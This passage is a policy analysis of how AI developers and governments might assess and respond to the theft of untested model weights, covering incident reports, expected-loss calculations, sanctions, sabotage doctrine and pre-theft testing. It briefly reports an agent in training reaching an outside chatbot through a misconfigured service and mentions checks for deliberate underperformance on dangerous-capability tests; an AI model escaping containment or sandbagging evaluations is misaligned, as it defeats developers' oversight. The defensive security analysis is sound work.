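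Staff could compare an event with claims the company had already written, which is much easier than deciding during an emergency whether the event could plausibly lead to disaster. The proposal would also catch near misses, as the rules for other dangerous industries do. An American nuclear plant had to file a report in 2024 because a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

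Laboratories that modify organisms must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if one escapes containment, even if nobody comes close to falling ill. This rule is probably the best precedent for reporting stolen weights. The laboratory must report the escape whether or not it has shown that the organism is dangerous, because the escape alone is reason enough to investigate the danger.

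The proposal works less well for an untested model, which may have no national security case. Ortega limits the proposal to models that the public can use, though he notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal models too. Without a case, there are no claims for a theft to weaken, so stealing a checkpoint halfway through training would not count as an incident under the proposal.

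Even if a case exists, a theft may not contradict it. A theft clearly weakens a case that relies on filters to stop users from getting help with weapons, because the thief can run the model without them. But a claim that the model isn't capable enough to help may be just as true after the theft. Ortega also admits that his rule gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the government could review each case and insist on some high-level claims.

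One fix would be to require developers to make a claim about security as soon as a large training run begins, such as "no unauthorised person can copy these weights". They could make that claim without knowing anything about the model's abilities, and any theft would disprove it. This would provide most of the benefit for untested models, but listing theft as an incident might be simpler.

Ortega's suggestions for what happens after a report may matter more than what triggers it. Ortega suggests that a government agency could demand documents and access to the model, including some access to its internal workings. If a model were stolen, officials could then test the copy the developer still has. Existing damage assessment procedures don't entitle them to do this when the model belongs to a private company.

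### What a useful first report says

A developer with no test results can still make a useful first report by separating facts from estimates, giving the estimates as ranges, listing the tests under way, and saying when the next update will come. The table shows how a developer might do this three days after discovering a theft.

| Subject | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| The theft | "Between March 2 and March 4, an intruder used an engineer's account to open every file of one checkpoint. At least 600 gigabytes left our network." |
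| Completeness of the copy | "We think there is a 70–90% chance that the intruder has the whole model. One storage system's logs are missing." |
| The model | "It is a base model, about 90% of the way through pretraining. It has no refusal training." |
| Its abilities | "With further training, it could probably find software flaws at least as well as our last released model. We cannot yet give an upper limit. We have no results for biology." |
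| The thief | "We do not know who did this. The methods do not rule out either criminals or a state." |
| Tests under way | "We expect automated cyber and biology scores on March 9 and the opinions of outside biologists on March 14." |
| Action so far | "We have closed the account and made a protected copy of the checkpoint and all logs." |
| What we need | "Please ask our cloud provider to keep its March records, which it will otherwise delete on April 1." |
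| Next update | "March 9 at noon, or sooner if we identify the thief or find that other checkpoints are missing." |

The entry on the model's abilities is the hardest to get right. If the developer hasn't tested the model, "We have not tested this" is much harder to misunderstand than "We have no evidence the model is dangerous." The second statement is true of any untested model, but an official could easily read it as reassurance. It might also be unlawful, since New York's law will forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models.

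Reporting only the worst case would also mislead officials, by overstating what is known about the danger. They can act on a lower estimate that acknowledges the damage could be worse, particularly if they know which test will narrow the uncertainty and when. If the cyber results are due in two days and the biology results in ten, they might call in cyber specialists first and keep the biologists on notice.

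A developer reporting a theft can easily forget to ask for help, and the request may be urgent because investigators can follow stolen data further if other companies still have their records. The police can often make those companies keep their records, which a developer usually can't do. Officials may also have seen the same intruder elsewhere, in which case the developer would learn more about the thief from them than from weeks of work on its own logs.

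Different authorities should get different reports. The FBI may need the intruder's methods, a federal testing body needs the model's details and test results, and a state office may need little more than the date and a contact. The developer could write one full version and cut it down for each recipient, provided the shorter versions don't contradict it.

### Waiting, false alarms and leaks

When developers delay reporting a theft, it is usually because they want to know more first. But even a 15-day deadline gives the thief two weeks to compress, copy and start training the model. If the developer can update its report, it can file early and add details later. The most important early facts, such as which account the intruder used, come from logs rather than tests.

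Waiting for test results before reporting the theft can also make the report less credible. If the developer comes forward three weeks later with reassuring results, officials will wonder whether it would have reported bad ones. Reporting the theft before the tests finish commits the developer to sharing the results, whatever they are.

Some early reports will be wrong. Unusual traffic may turn out to be a badly configured backup, and by then agencies may have assigned investigators or quietly warned possible targets. Officials may respond slowly to the next report from a developer that has raised several false alarms. The developer can limit the harm to its credibility by giving a probability from the start, such as "We think there is a 30% chance that someone copied the weights," instead of stating that the model has been stolen. That estimate will still have been reasonable if nobody copied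 them. The developer should withdraw a mistaken report as promptly as it sent it.

A leaked report could do more harm than a false alarm. Criminals who copied an unfamiliar checkpoint along with everything else might never run it. But if they learned from the report that it was the developer's strongest model and unusually good at hacking, they could use it, raise the price or find a state that wanted to buy it. Even a thief who already knew the model's value would learn which dangers the developer was testing for and when it expected results.

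The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model's abilities out of the first written notice. It could write that someone has probably copied the weights of an unreleased model, and give a telephone number. It could then give the test results to a federal agency in person or through a classified system. Keeping the abilities out of the notice would matter in New York, for example, because the new office may pass reports to other government bodies, and each transfer adds people who could leak them.

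Secrecy also has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts helped people understand the Hugging Face break-in because they could discuss it in public, and that warnings about software flaws can protect companies that would otherwise not hear of them. This is a reason to publish what defenders can use and withhold what would mainly help the thief, such as a ranking of the model's strongest abilities.

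The developer should also avoid sending the report through systems the intruder may still be able to read. An intruder with access to the company's security tools, such as OpenAI's models gained in July, might read an emailed report before the government does. It is safer to make first contact by telephone, using a device that was never connected to the affected network.

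## Choosing a response before the results are in

The developer and its government have to make some decisions while most of the tests are still running. Closing the breach makes sense whatever the model can do, but an attack on the thief's computers could do more harm than the theft if the model is weak or someone else has it.

### Sorting the responses

A response is worth making early if it is easy to undo and depends little on what the model can do or who stole it.

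| Response | Does its value depend on what the model can do? | Does it require knowing the thief? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the breach | No | No | Yes |
| Watching for use of the model | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Finding software flaws with the retained copy, so that makers can fix them | Partly | No | The search can stop, but nobody can take back a report |
| Warning likely targets in private | Partly | No | Only in part |
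| Warning the public | Largely | No | No |
| Indicting the thieves | Slightly | Yes | Yes, prosecutors can drop charges |
| Imposing sanctions | Partly | Yes | Yes, but the other side may already have retaliated |
| Sabotaging the thief's computers | Almost entirely | Yes | No |
| Using military force | Entirely | Yes | No |

The developer can start on the first three immediately. Closing the breach stops the thief from coming back for a better checkpoint or the training code. Watching for the model means looking for offers to sell it, services whose outputs match its fingerprint, and attacks that seem beyond the suspected thief's usual skill. This monitoring is cheap and may also help identify the thief.

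Private warnings require some idea of the danger, because a power company and a supplier of synthetic DNA need to prepare for different things. Prosecutors could bring an indictment without test results, since the crime is the theft, but they would have to name someone. Sanctions also require a known culprit. Sabotage or force requires strong evidence that the model is dangerous and that the target has it. The developer also has to wait for the results before deciding whether to release the model.

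### A worked example

The hardest decisions are about expensive responses that would help a lot if the model is dangerous, such as emergency work to protect hospitals and power companies. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the stolen model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm if nobody responded. A strong response does the equivalent of 10 units of harm, whether or not the model is dangerous, and cuts the harm from a dangerous model to 40 units.

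- **Acting now** has an expected loss of 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18.
- **Doing nothing** has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20.

Acting is slightly better. The two options are equally good when the probability of danger equals the cost of the response divided by the harm it would prevent:

p = 10 / (100 − 40) ≈ 17%

No developer can estimate the danger of an untested model accurately enough to tell 20% from 15%, but a mistake this close to the break-even point adds little to the expected loss. If the true probability were 15%, the expected loss would be 16 from acting and 15 from doing nothing.

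The third option is to wait for test results and respond only if they show danger. Suppose the test is perfect, but responding late leaves *L* units of harm instead of 40. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × (10 + *L*), which is less than 18 only if *L* is below 80. If each day of delay added 5 units to *L*, waiting would be better for any test that took less than eight days.

### How test results change the answer

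Real tests are sometimes wrong. With the error rates used earlier for the developer's own tests, a negative result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 8%, and a positive result raises it to 64%.

After a negative result, the strong response has an expected loss of about 13, compared with 8 for doing nothing. After a positive result, the strong response has an expected loss of about 35, compared with about 64 for doing nothing. The developer would therefore respond only if the test was positive.

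Waiting for this test is less attractive than waiting for a perfect one, because it would miss some dangerous models. The expected loss has three parts:

- The test misses a dangerous model 6% of the time, at a cost of 100, which adds 6.
- The test is positive 22% of the time and sets off a response that costs 10, which adds 2.2.
- The test catches a dangerous model 14% of the time, and the late response leaves *L* units of harm, which adds 0.14 × *L*.

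The total is below 18 only if *L* is below 70. At 5 units a day, the developer could justify waiting just under six days, which is long enough for automated benchmarks but far too short for a study with human participants.

Being able to cancel the response makes acting before the results are in more attractive. Suppose the developer and its government start the strong response at once but can call it off after a negative result, having used only 2 of the 10 units. The expected loss falls from 18 to about 15.4, even if the cancelled response did no lasting good. Waiting would then be better only if a late response kept the harm below about 51, which would require results in about two days.

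The answer also depends on the costs and harms, as the next table shows.

| What changes in the example | Break-even probability | Respond after a negative test (8%)? | Respond before testing (20%)? | Respond after a positive test (64%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | No | Yes | Yes |
| All the harms are 10 times as large | 1.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The response costs 40, because the other side may retaliate | 67% | No | No | No |
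| The response cuts the harm only to 60 | 25% | No | No | Yes |
| The response is a warning that costs 1 and cuts the harm to 85 | 7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When every answer in a row is the same, this test could not change the decision, so the developer has no reason to wait for it. The same is true if the developer starts with a 50% estimate, because a negative result would lower that estimate only to 25%, still above the 17% needed for the strong response.

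The amount of harm is probably the least certain number. Nobody can say whether a stolen model would do 100 units of damage or 1,000, and a tenfold error changes the decision far more than any plausible test result. Officials who agree completely about the tests may therefore still disagree about what to do.

### The case for assuming the worst

A small chance of very large harm is enough to justify a strong response. AI developers have followed this reasoning with their own models, applying stronger protections because they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability.

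In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" standard, although it had not determined that the model needed those protections. The standard required filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and security strong enough to stop sophisticated criminals from stealing the weights. Under Anthropic's policy, a model gets the stronger protections unless the company has shown that it is sufficiently far below the capability threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4 because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests.

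OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar decision that July. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. The agent was no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments. It corrected laboratory procedures better than they did but still scored below the median expert. It correctly answered four of 10 very hard questions that relied on searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts found mistakes in its advice that could set back someone with some experience by months.

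OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together carry a model across it. The same reasoning applies well to a stolen model that is slightly better than one the developer has tested. A developer that only checks whether the latest improvement was large may never notice that it has passed the threshold.

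One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without strong safeguards. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an essential kind of precaution. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason. By December 2025, the company was planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months.

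OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes what is probably the most useful precedent for a theft, because it involved an unreleased model and only preliminary tests. After a few days of results, OpenAI decided it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in the model, Astra. By the next day it was adding protection for the weights and pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the announcement, still calls the evidence about Astra preliminary. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have gone at least that long without the extra protection.

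### The case against

All these companies were taking precautions with their own models that they could relax later. Anthropic said it might remove the extra protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. The precautions may have annoyed customers when a filter blocked a harmless question, but they did not risk retaliation from a government. The precedents therefore support the early responses well, such as closing the breach and warning defenders, but give much weaker support for sanctions or sabotage.

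Even these precautions sometimes delayed work and raised computing costs. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some of these measures were a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to the uncertainty about Astra.

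Assuming the worst can also be wrong. Wallace and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, and it still fell short of the High level. OpenAI could instead have treated the model as highly dangerous in biology, as it had treated ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier. A government that had assumed the worst about a stolen copy might have started a serious dispute over a model that added little to what anyone could already download.

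False alarms can also make later responses less effective. If officials respond strongly to every theft with a 20% chance of danger, about four in five of those responses will be to harmless models. Hospitals and power companies that have done emergency work over four harmless models may act more slowly the fifth time. If the delay means the response cuts the harm only to 60, the break-even probability rises to 25%, and a strong response is no longer justified at 20%.

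A strong public reaction, such as announcing sanctions, could also reveal the model's value to the thief, as a leaked report could. Officials can lower this risk by choosing responses that look routine, such as an ordinary software update. The best-known example is the NSA's warning to Microsoft, which also shows how hard it is to keep such a response secret.

### The NSA's warning about EternalBlue

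For more than five years, the NSA used a hacking tool called EternalBlue that exploited a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows. Some officials wondered whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept the flaw secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the tool (Goodin, *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*, drawing on reporting by The Washington Post).

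The Shadow Brokers published a first set of NSA tools in August 2016. After a debate, Obama administration officials decided to alert the affected companies, partly because the theft had already reduced the tools' value for spying. In January 2017 the group offered more tools for sale. Microsoft released a patch in March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue about a month later. Windows users then learned that Microsoft had already fixed the flaws (Fortune, 2017).

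Because of the warning, the patch came out before the tool did. But many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used a modified version of EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. Hospitals turned away patients, and banks and government agencies shut down computers.

A former Pentagon cybersecurity official blamed this partly on senior officials, none of whom had told the public how serious the flaw was. But a loud warning might have led other hackers to study the patch to find the flaw. Still, once the patch was available, the case for a loud warning was probably stronger, because the thieves already had the tool and only the defenders lacked information.

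The quiet approach did not stay secret for long either. Microsoft cancelled its February updates at the last minute for the first time, and did not say who had reported the flaw it fixed in March. Outsiders guessed from these clues that the NSA had warned the company. A thief watching for a reaction could have made the same guess.

Critics faulted the NSA for keeping the flaw secret. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) complained that the agency seemed to weigh disclosure seriously only when it could no longer prevent a leak. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the episode to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

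The security firm Symantec later found that a group with links to Chinese intelligence had used some NSA-linked exploits almost a year before the Shadow Brokers leak, as The Hacker News' *nsa hacking tools* page reports. Publication is therefore a poor signal for when to start defending. If a model is stolen, the first attacks could likewise come long before outsiders know of the theft.

### Finding the flaws before the thief does

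The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue exploited, so it could tell Microsoft what to fix. A developer that loses an untested model doesn't know which flaws to report, because the thief might use the model to find hundreds that nobody knows about yet.

The developer can produce part of the list by running its retained copy on widely used software, such as operating systems and the programs that control power grids, and can report any flaws it finds to the makers. When OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, it argued generally that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

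This search also tests the model's cyber abilities. If the model finds many serious flaws, the developer has strong evidence that those abilities are dangerous and has already begun to reduce the harm. If it finds few, the developer has used little more than computing time, although a thief with better tools might still find more.

The developer and the thief won't find all the same flaws, because a model's output varies between runs and the thief may search different software. Suppose the developer finds 60% of the flaws the thief would have used, and users install fixes for half of those in time. The search would then prevent the thief from using 30% of the flaws. WannaCry suggests that getting people to install the fixes would be the slower part.

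A government might want to keep some of the flaws secret for its own spying, as the NSA did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. The theft weakens the argument for doing so, because the thief could use the stolen copy to find the same flaws at any time and exploit them against that government's networks.

The developer could also let trusted defenders use the model. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity plan that advanced cyber abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long, so defenders need access to strong tools. After a theft, at least one outsider already has those abilities. But each person given access could misuse or leak the model, and the developer might not yet know what else it can do.

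Early responses can prevent less of the harm if the model's main danger is biological weapons rather than cyberattacks. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can tighten their screening of orders within days, but new vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches.

### Sanctions in phases

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* sets out a series of sanctions against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs. It concentrates on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which Anthropic had accused of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The sanctions would come in three phases:

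1. The Commerce Department puts the companies on its Entity List, so that American suppliers need a licence to sell to them and should normally expect a refusal.
2. The President creates a new sanctions programme for the theft of AI capabilities. It bans American cloud companies from providing the listed companies with computing power for training, and freezes the assets of individuals who took part.
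3. If the companies still don't change their behaviour, the government blocks almost all dealings with them and threatens foreign cloud companies that help them.

Each phase has clear conditions for lifting the pressure. Just Security argues that going straight to the third phase would risk retaliation and give up the leverage of being able to threaten something worse.

The first phase could work fairly well for the theft of an untested model. The government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. That standard probably wouldn't require proof of what the model can do, but it would require evidence against a particular company. A careful thief may leave far less evidence than 24,000 fraudulent accounts would.

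The ban on cloud computing could help more directly by making it harder for a company to run or improve the stolen model, but it would do little against a thief with enough chips of its own.

The conditions for lifting sanctions over distillation are harder to apply to theft. A company can stop distilling and close its fraudulent accounts, and the American developer may be able to see that it has, but a company that stole a model can't prove that it has deleted every copy. The government would probably have to set conditions it could observe, such as no further thefts and no publication of the weights.

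The theft of weights might also fall under laws that Just Security sets aside when discussing distillation. The case for trade-secret sanctions or charges over distillation is weaker because it is unclear whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets. The weights of an unreleased model are much more plausibly a trade secret. But an indictment would be hard to enforce against someone in China, so it would mainly serve as a public accusation backed by evidence.

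China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which it has done before. The US has little ability to process some of these minerals itself. In the worked example, retaliation like this could raise the harm of responding from 10 to 40, and then even a positive test would not be enough to justify a response.

The threat of retaliation has already slowed the first phase. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025. By June 2026, the administration still had not listed them because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. A delay that long could outlast much of the advantage a thief gets from a stolen model. In September, three agencies took the milder step of publicly naming six Chinese companies over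 distillation, eSecurity Planet reported. Naming a company is quicker than sanctioning it, but it doesn't stop the company from using what it took.

### Sabotage and the deterrence proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the proposal for stronger action that is most relevant to a theft. They argue that any great power will sabotage a rival's AI project if doing so can prevent the rival from gaining overwhelming dominance through AI or losing control of a very powerful AI. Each side therefore has reason to hold back, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

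One proposed ladder of increasingly serious actions begins with spying on developers, followed by covert sabotage, such as secretly making a rival's training go badly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. The ladder places the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, above ordinary spying.

A government that accepted this ladder could treat a state's theft of an untested model as a serious hostile act before knowing whether the model was any good. That seems risky, because an intelligence service might have copied the checkpoint along with thousands of other files without knowing what it was, or the thieves might have been criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each rung means so that nobody misreads an attack, but such an agreement is of limited use while the attacker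 is unknown.

The trigger for sabotage is also a matter of belief, since a state can expect a rival to disable its project if the rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". When a model is untested, estimates of its danger vary widely, and a frightened government could easily settle on the high end.

In the worked example, if the risk of retaliation raises the harm from sabotage to 40, sabotage breaks even at a 67% chance that the model is dangerous *and* the target has it. After a positive test, the model has a 64% chance of being dangerous. If there is also a 60% chance that a particular state is the thief, and the two are independent, the combined probability is only 38%. To reach 67%, officials would need to be about 82% sure of each. Even the 67% threshold is too low, because the example assumes that attacking an innocent state does the same harm as attacking a guilty one.

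Sabotage also works better against a project in progress than against a stolen copy. Most of the attacks in the proposal disrupt training or disable large data centres. They might slow down a thief who was training the model further, but the thief could keep the weights on a hard drive and start again somewhere else.

Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly relaxed about theft by a superpower. They think it implausible that American developers could keep out the most capable states without years of effort and losing much of their international staff. They want security that can stop terrorists and ideological insiders, and suggest that publicly releasing a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. This seems to imply that such a theft would not by itself justify sabotage, and that the victim would watch for signs that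 the thief was using the model in a bid for dominance.

They consider terrorists and small hostile states too unpredictable for deterrence, and would instead limit what these groups can do, mainly by tracking AI chips and stopping smugglers. The US has been moving in this direction. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Such rules may limit what a future thief can do with a model, but they can't take away chips the thief already has.

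A rival that steals an untested model can test it, and may learn that the developer is much closer to a dominant AI than the rival had thought. By the logic of the proposal, the rival might then sabotage the developer's next training run. The developer therefore has reason to protect its current training as well as its stored weights, even if it expects the thief never to use the stolen copy.

The victim and a superpower that has stolen the model may share an interest in keeping it from everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the US worked with the Soviet Union and China on the security of dangerous weapons because none of them wanted terrorists to get the weapons. If officials become confident that a state has the model, they could privately urge that state to guard its copy well. This would reveal that they knew about the theft, but its drawbacks would be far smaller than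 those of sabotage. It would be sensible even if tests had not yet shown how dangerous the model was.

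## Preparing the assessment before any theft

In the worked example, a developer could justify waiting just under six days for its test results. Its expected loss would be 13.8 units if it already had the results on the day of the theft, 15.2 if it waited two days for them, and 18 if it launched the full response without testing. A developer can also do much of the investigators' work in advance, such as listing its checkpoints and protecting its logs.

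### Testing a model while it is still in training

A developer can run short automated tests on checkpoints at set points during training. If a round of tests starts every *T* days and takes *R* days, the latest results come from a checkpoint that is at most *T* + *R* days old, and *T*/2 + *R* days old on average. With weekly tests that take two days, that checkpoint would be at most nine days old, and 5.5 days old on average.

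The table compares several practices for an illustrative model that trains for 90 days and is then used internally for 42 days before release. The 42-day period is based on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

| Practice | Most days of training without up-to-date results | Most days of internal use without results |
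|---|---|---|
| Full tests only before release | 90 | 42 |
| A report every three months on models in internal use | 90 | 42 |
| A report within 14 days of a new model entering internal use | 90 | 14 |
| Short tests just before internal use | 90 | 0 |
| Short tests each time training compute doubles | 47 | 0 |
| Short tests every week | 9 | 0 |

A quarterly report is no better than testing before release, because this model could enter internal use and reach the public between two reports. Testing just before internal use covers the period of internal use, but a model stolen at any point during training would still be untested.

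Testing at each doubling of compute leaves a long time between later tests, since the second half of the run is a single doubling. But a stolen checkpoint would have been trained with at most about twice the compute of the last one tested, so this schedule may be good enough for pretraining. Weekly tests make more sense in post-training, when a model's abilities can change a lot with little extra compute.

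These figures cover only short tests. No developer could repeat a two-month laboratory study every week, so a model would be only partly tested even in the case shown in the last row.

Early tests, especially those run before post-training, can also understate what the finished model will do. The developer can partly correct for this by giving every checkpoint the same brief post-training, without training it to refuse requests, before testing it. Tests on later versions miss things too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company discovered only after staff began using a model.

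### A file on each internal model

An assessor would save time on the first day if the developer already had a short, current file on each model. The file would list the model's training compute, pretraining loss and post-training tasks, its test results with the date and checkpoint for each, and the dangers nobody has tested for.

Delaney and colleagues propose a risk report that would supply much of this. A developer would write one whenever staff start using a system riskier than anything the company has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes its behaviour harder to predict. If a change seriously undermined the earlier safety argument, the developer would update the report within 14 days.

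Two of their recommendations would be especially useful after a theft. They want developers to compare an internal model's dangerous abilities with those of public models, which would give an early estimate of marginal risk. They also want developers to give a reason for leaving out any kind of evidence, because a reader otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap.

Delaney and colleagues focus on rogue employees and misbehaving models. They mostly set aside outside hackers because they think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a released one. Even if that is true, a file meant for damage assessment would have to cover outside thieves too, and it would have to begin during training rather than when staff start using the model.

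An old file can mislead people who trust it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. Findings in a model's file could lapse the same way. For example, a reassuring cyber result could expire as soon as the developer starts training the model on hacking tasks.

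### Copies, logs and a protected reference copy

The developer also needs a list of its checkpoints. Each entry would give the location, the date, the people and accounts with access, and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Investigators could then match a recovered file to an exact checkpoint. The list should include old models that are still capable and versions without refusals, since staff may pay less attention to these than to the newest model.

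Keeping every checkpoint is expensive and gives a thief more to steal. A 90-day run that saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour produces 2,160 of them, or about 4.3 petabytes. If the developer moved one checkpoint a week to protected storage and deleted the rest once they were no longer needed for training, it would keep about 13, totaling 26 terabytes. If a thief took a checkpoint that the developer had since deleted, the nearest remaining one would usually be from within three or four days of it, and the developer could test the checkpoints from before and after.

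Logs need protection from an intruder who has gained administrator access. The developer can send a second copy to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones for a fixed period. That storage needs separate accounts, so that a password stolen from the research network doesn't open it. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, which makes later tampering easy to detect. These measures don't help if the system never recorded the thief's activity.

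Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an "eyes on everything" goal of collecting logs of all critical AI development in one place and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. This could shorten an investigation considerably. But an intruder who got into a central log store could learn a great deal and might be able to cover their tracks, so the unalterable copy matters more as logs become more centralised.

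The developer may also have to shut down its systems when it needs them for testing. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A shutdown of the same length after a theft would delay testing by 11 days. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, and the output also stops if the control fails. The control is sensible for containment, but an emergency stop could halt the assessment too.

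A protected reference copy avoids this problem if it can run on separate machines. It should include the software that runs the model, the test programs, and the instructions for removing refusals, because testers who had only the weights would have to rebuild everything else. The developer should start it up occasionally to check that it works.

Reserving 32 chips for this would cost about $560,000 a year, assuming $2 an hour per chip. It would be cheaper to keep the copy offline and agree in advance which computers the testers could take over.

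### What developers promise and what they do

At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to assess the risks of their leading models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to test a model during training. OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) that it remained committed to its Seoul promises.

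OpenAI's later rules are similarly flexible. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model at the High level is deployed. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The Critical rule can only work if OpenAI tests models early enough to notice when one reaches that level.

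OpenAI tightened its approach in autumn 2026. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It was still working on a framework for this. In November it described two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before moving from research to use by staff and another before release.

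According to 日本時事新聞, before staff use the model, OpenAI tests whether it respects restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. OpenAI also adds filters against cyber and biological misuse at that stage. Those filters would not apply to stolen weights, and the test results would be of little use in judging how much the model could help with a weapon.

Anthropic's practice with Mythos Preview was closer to what a damage assessment needs. Delaney and colleagues cite a 24-hour review before internal use, which included checks for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. But this review comes too late to help assess a checkpoint stolen earlier in training.

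State laws add little pressure to test sooner. California and New York require large developers to publish their approach to risks from internal use and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for that approach.

Other companies have written rules that depend on tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies.

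Some outside evidence suggests that practice falls short. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Their complaint is about safeguards rather than tests and doesn't include a rate for each company.

Broad promises that developers don't keep may be worse than narrow ones. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't follow. This seems right for damage assessment, because an official who knows that a model is untested can ask for tests, while one who relies on a promised test that never happened may lose several days.

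### Who in government could do the work

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that the US government should be formally responsible for "authoritatively evaluating" what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models. It calls for at least one lead institution that can work inside AI companies while protecting their trade secrets.

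The argument is partly that companies have a conflict of interest when they "grade their own homework". Some evaluations also need information that only governments have, such as classified intelligence. Both points apply strongly to a theft, because the developer has reason to prefer a low estimate of the damage and may know almost nothing about the thief.

Zelikow and colleagues accept that agencies may lack the expertise and computers to do all of this alone, so an official estimate would still depend heavily on the developer's help. They also think evaluators should inform elected governments about risks and benefits rather than decide how to balance them. So after a theft, the evaluators would estimate the danger and leave decisions about sanctions to others.

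The work would probably need several bodies:

| Body | What it could contribute | Its main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests of dangerous abilities, and existing contacts with developers | Its agreements with developers are voluntary and concern models before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | A second set of tests by a different team | It would need permission to see an American company's model |
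| US Energy Department laboratories | Secure computers and knowledge of weapons | Staff may never have used the model |
| Intelligence agencies | Evidence about the thief, its chips and its other models | They may be unable to share their evidence with the developer |

The American centre is the natural coordinator. A presidential memorandum in October 2024 made its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, a hub that could do classified work with national security agencies. The American and British institutes had also agreed to work together, and by the end of that year they were testing models from three leading companies before release. Zelikow and colleagues thought Britain might be further ahead in sensitive security evaluations.

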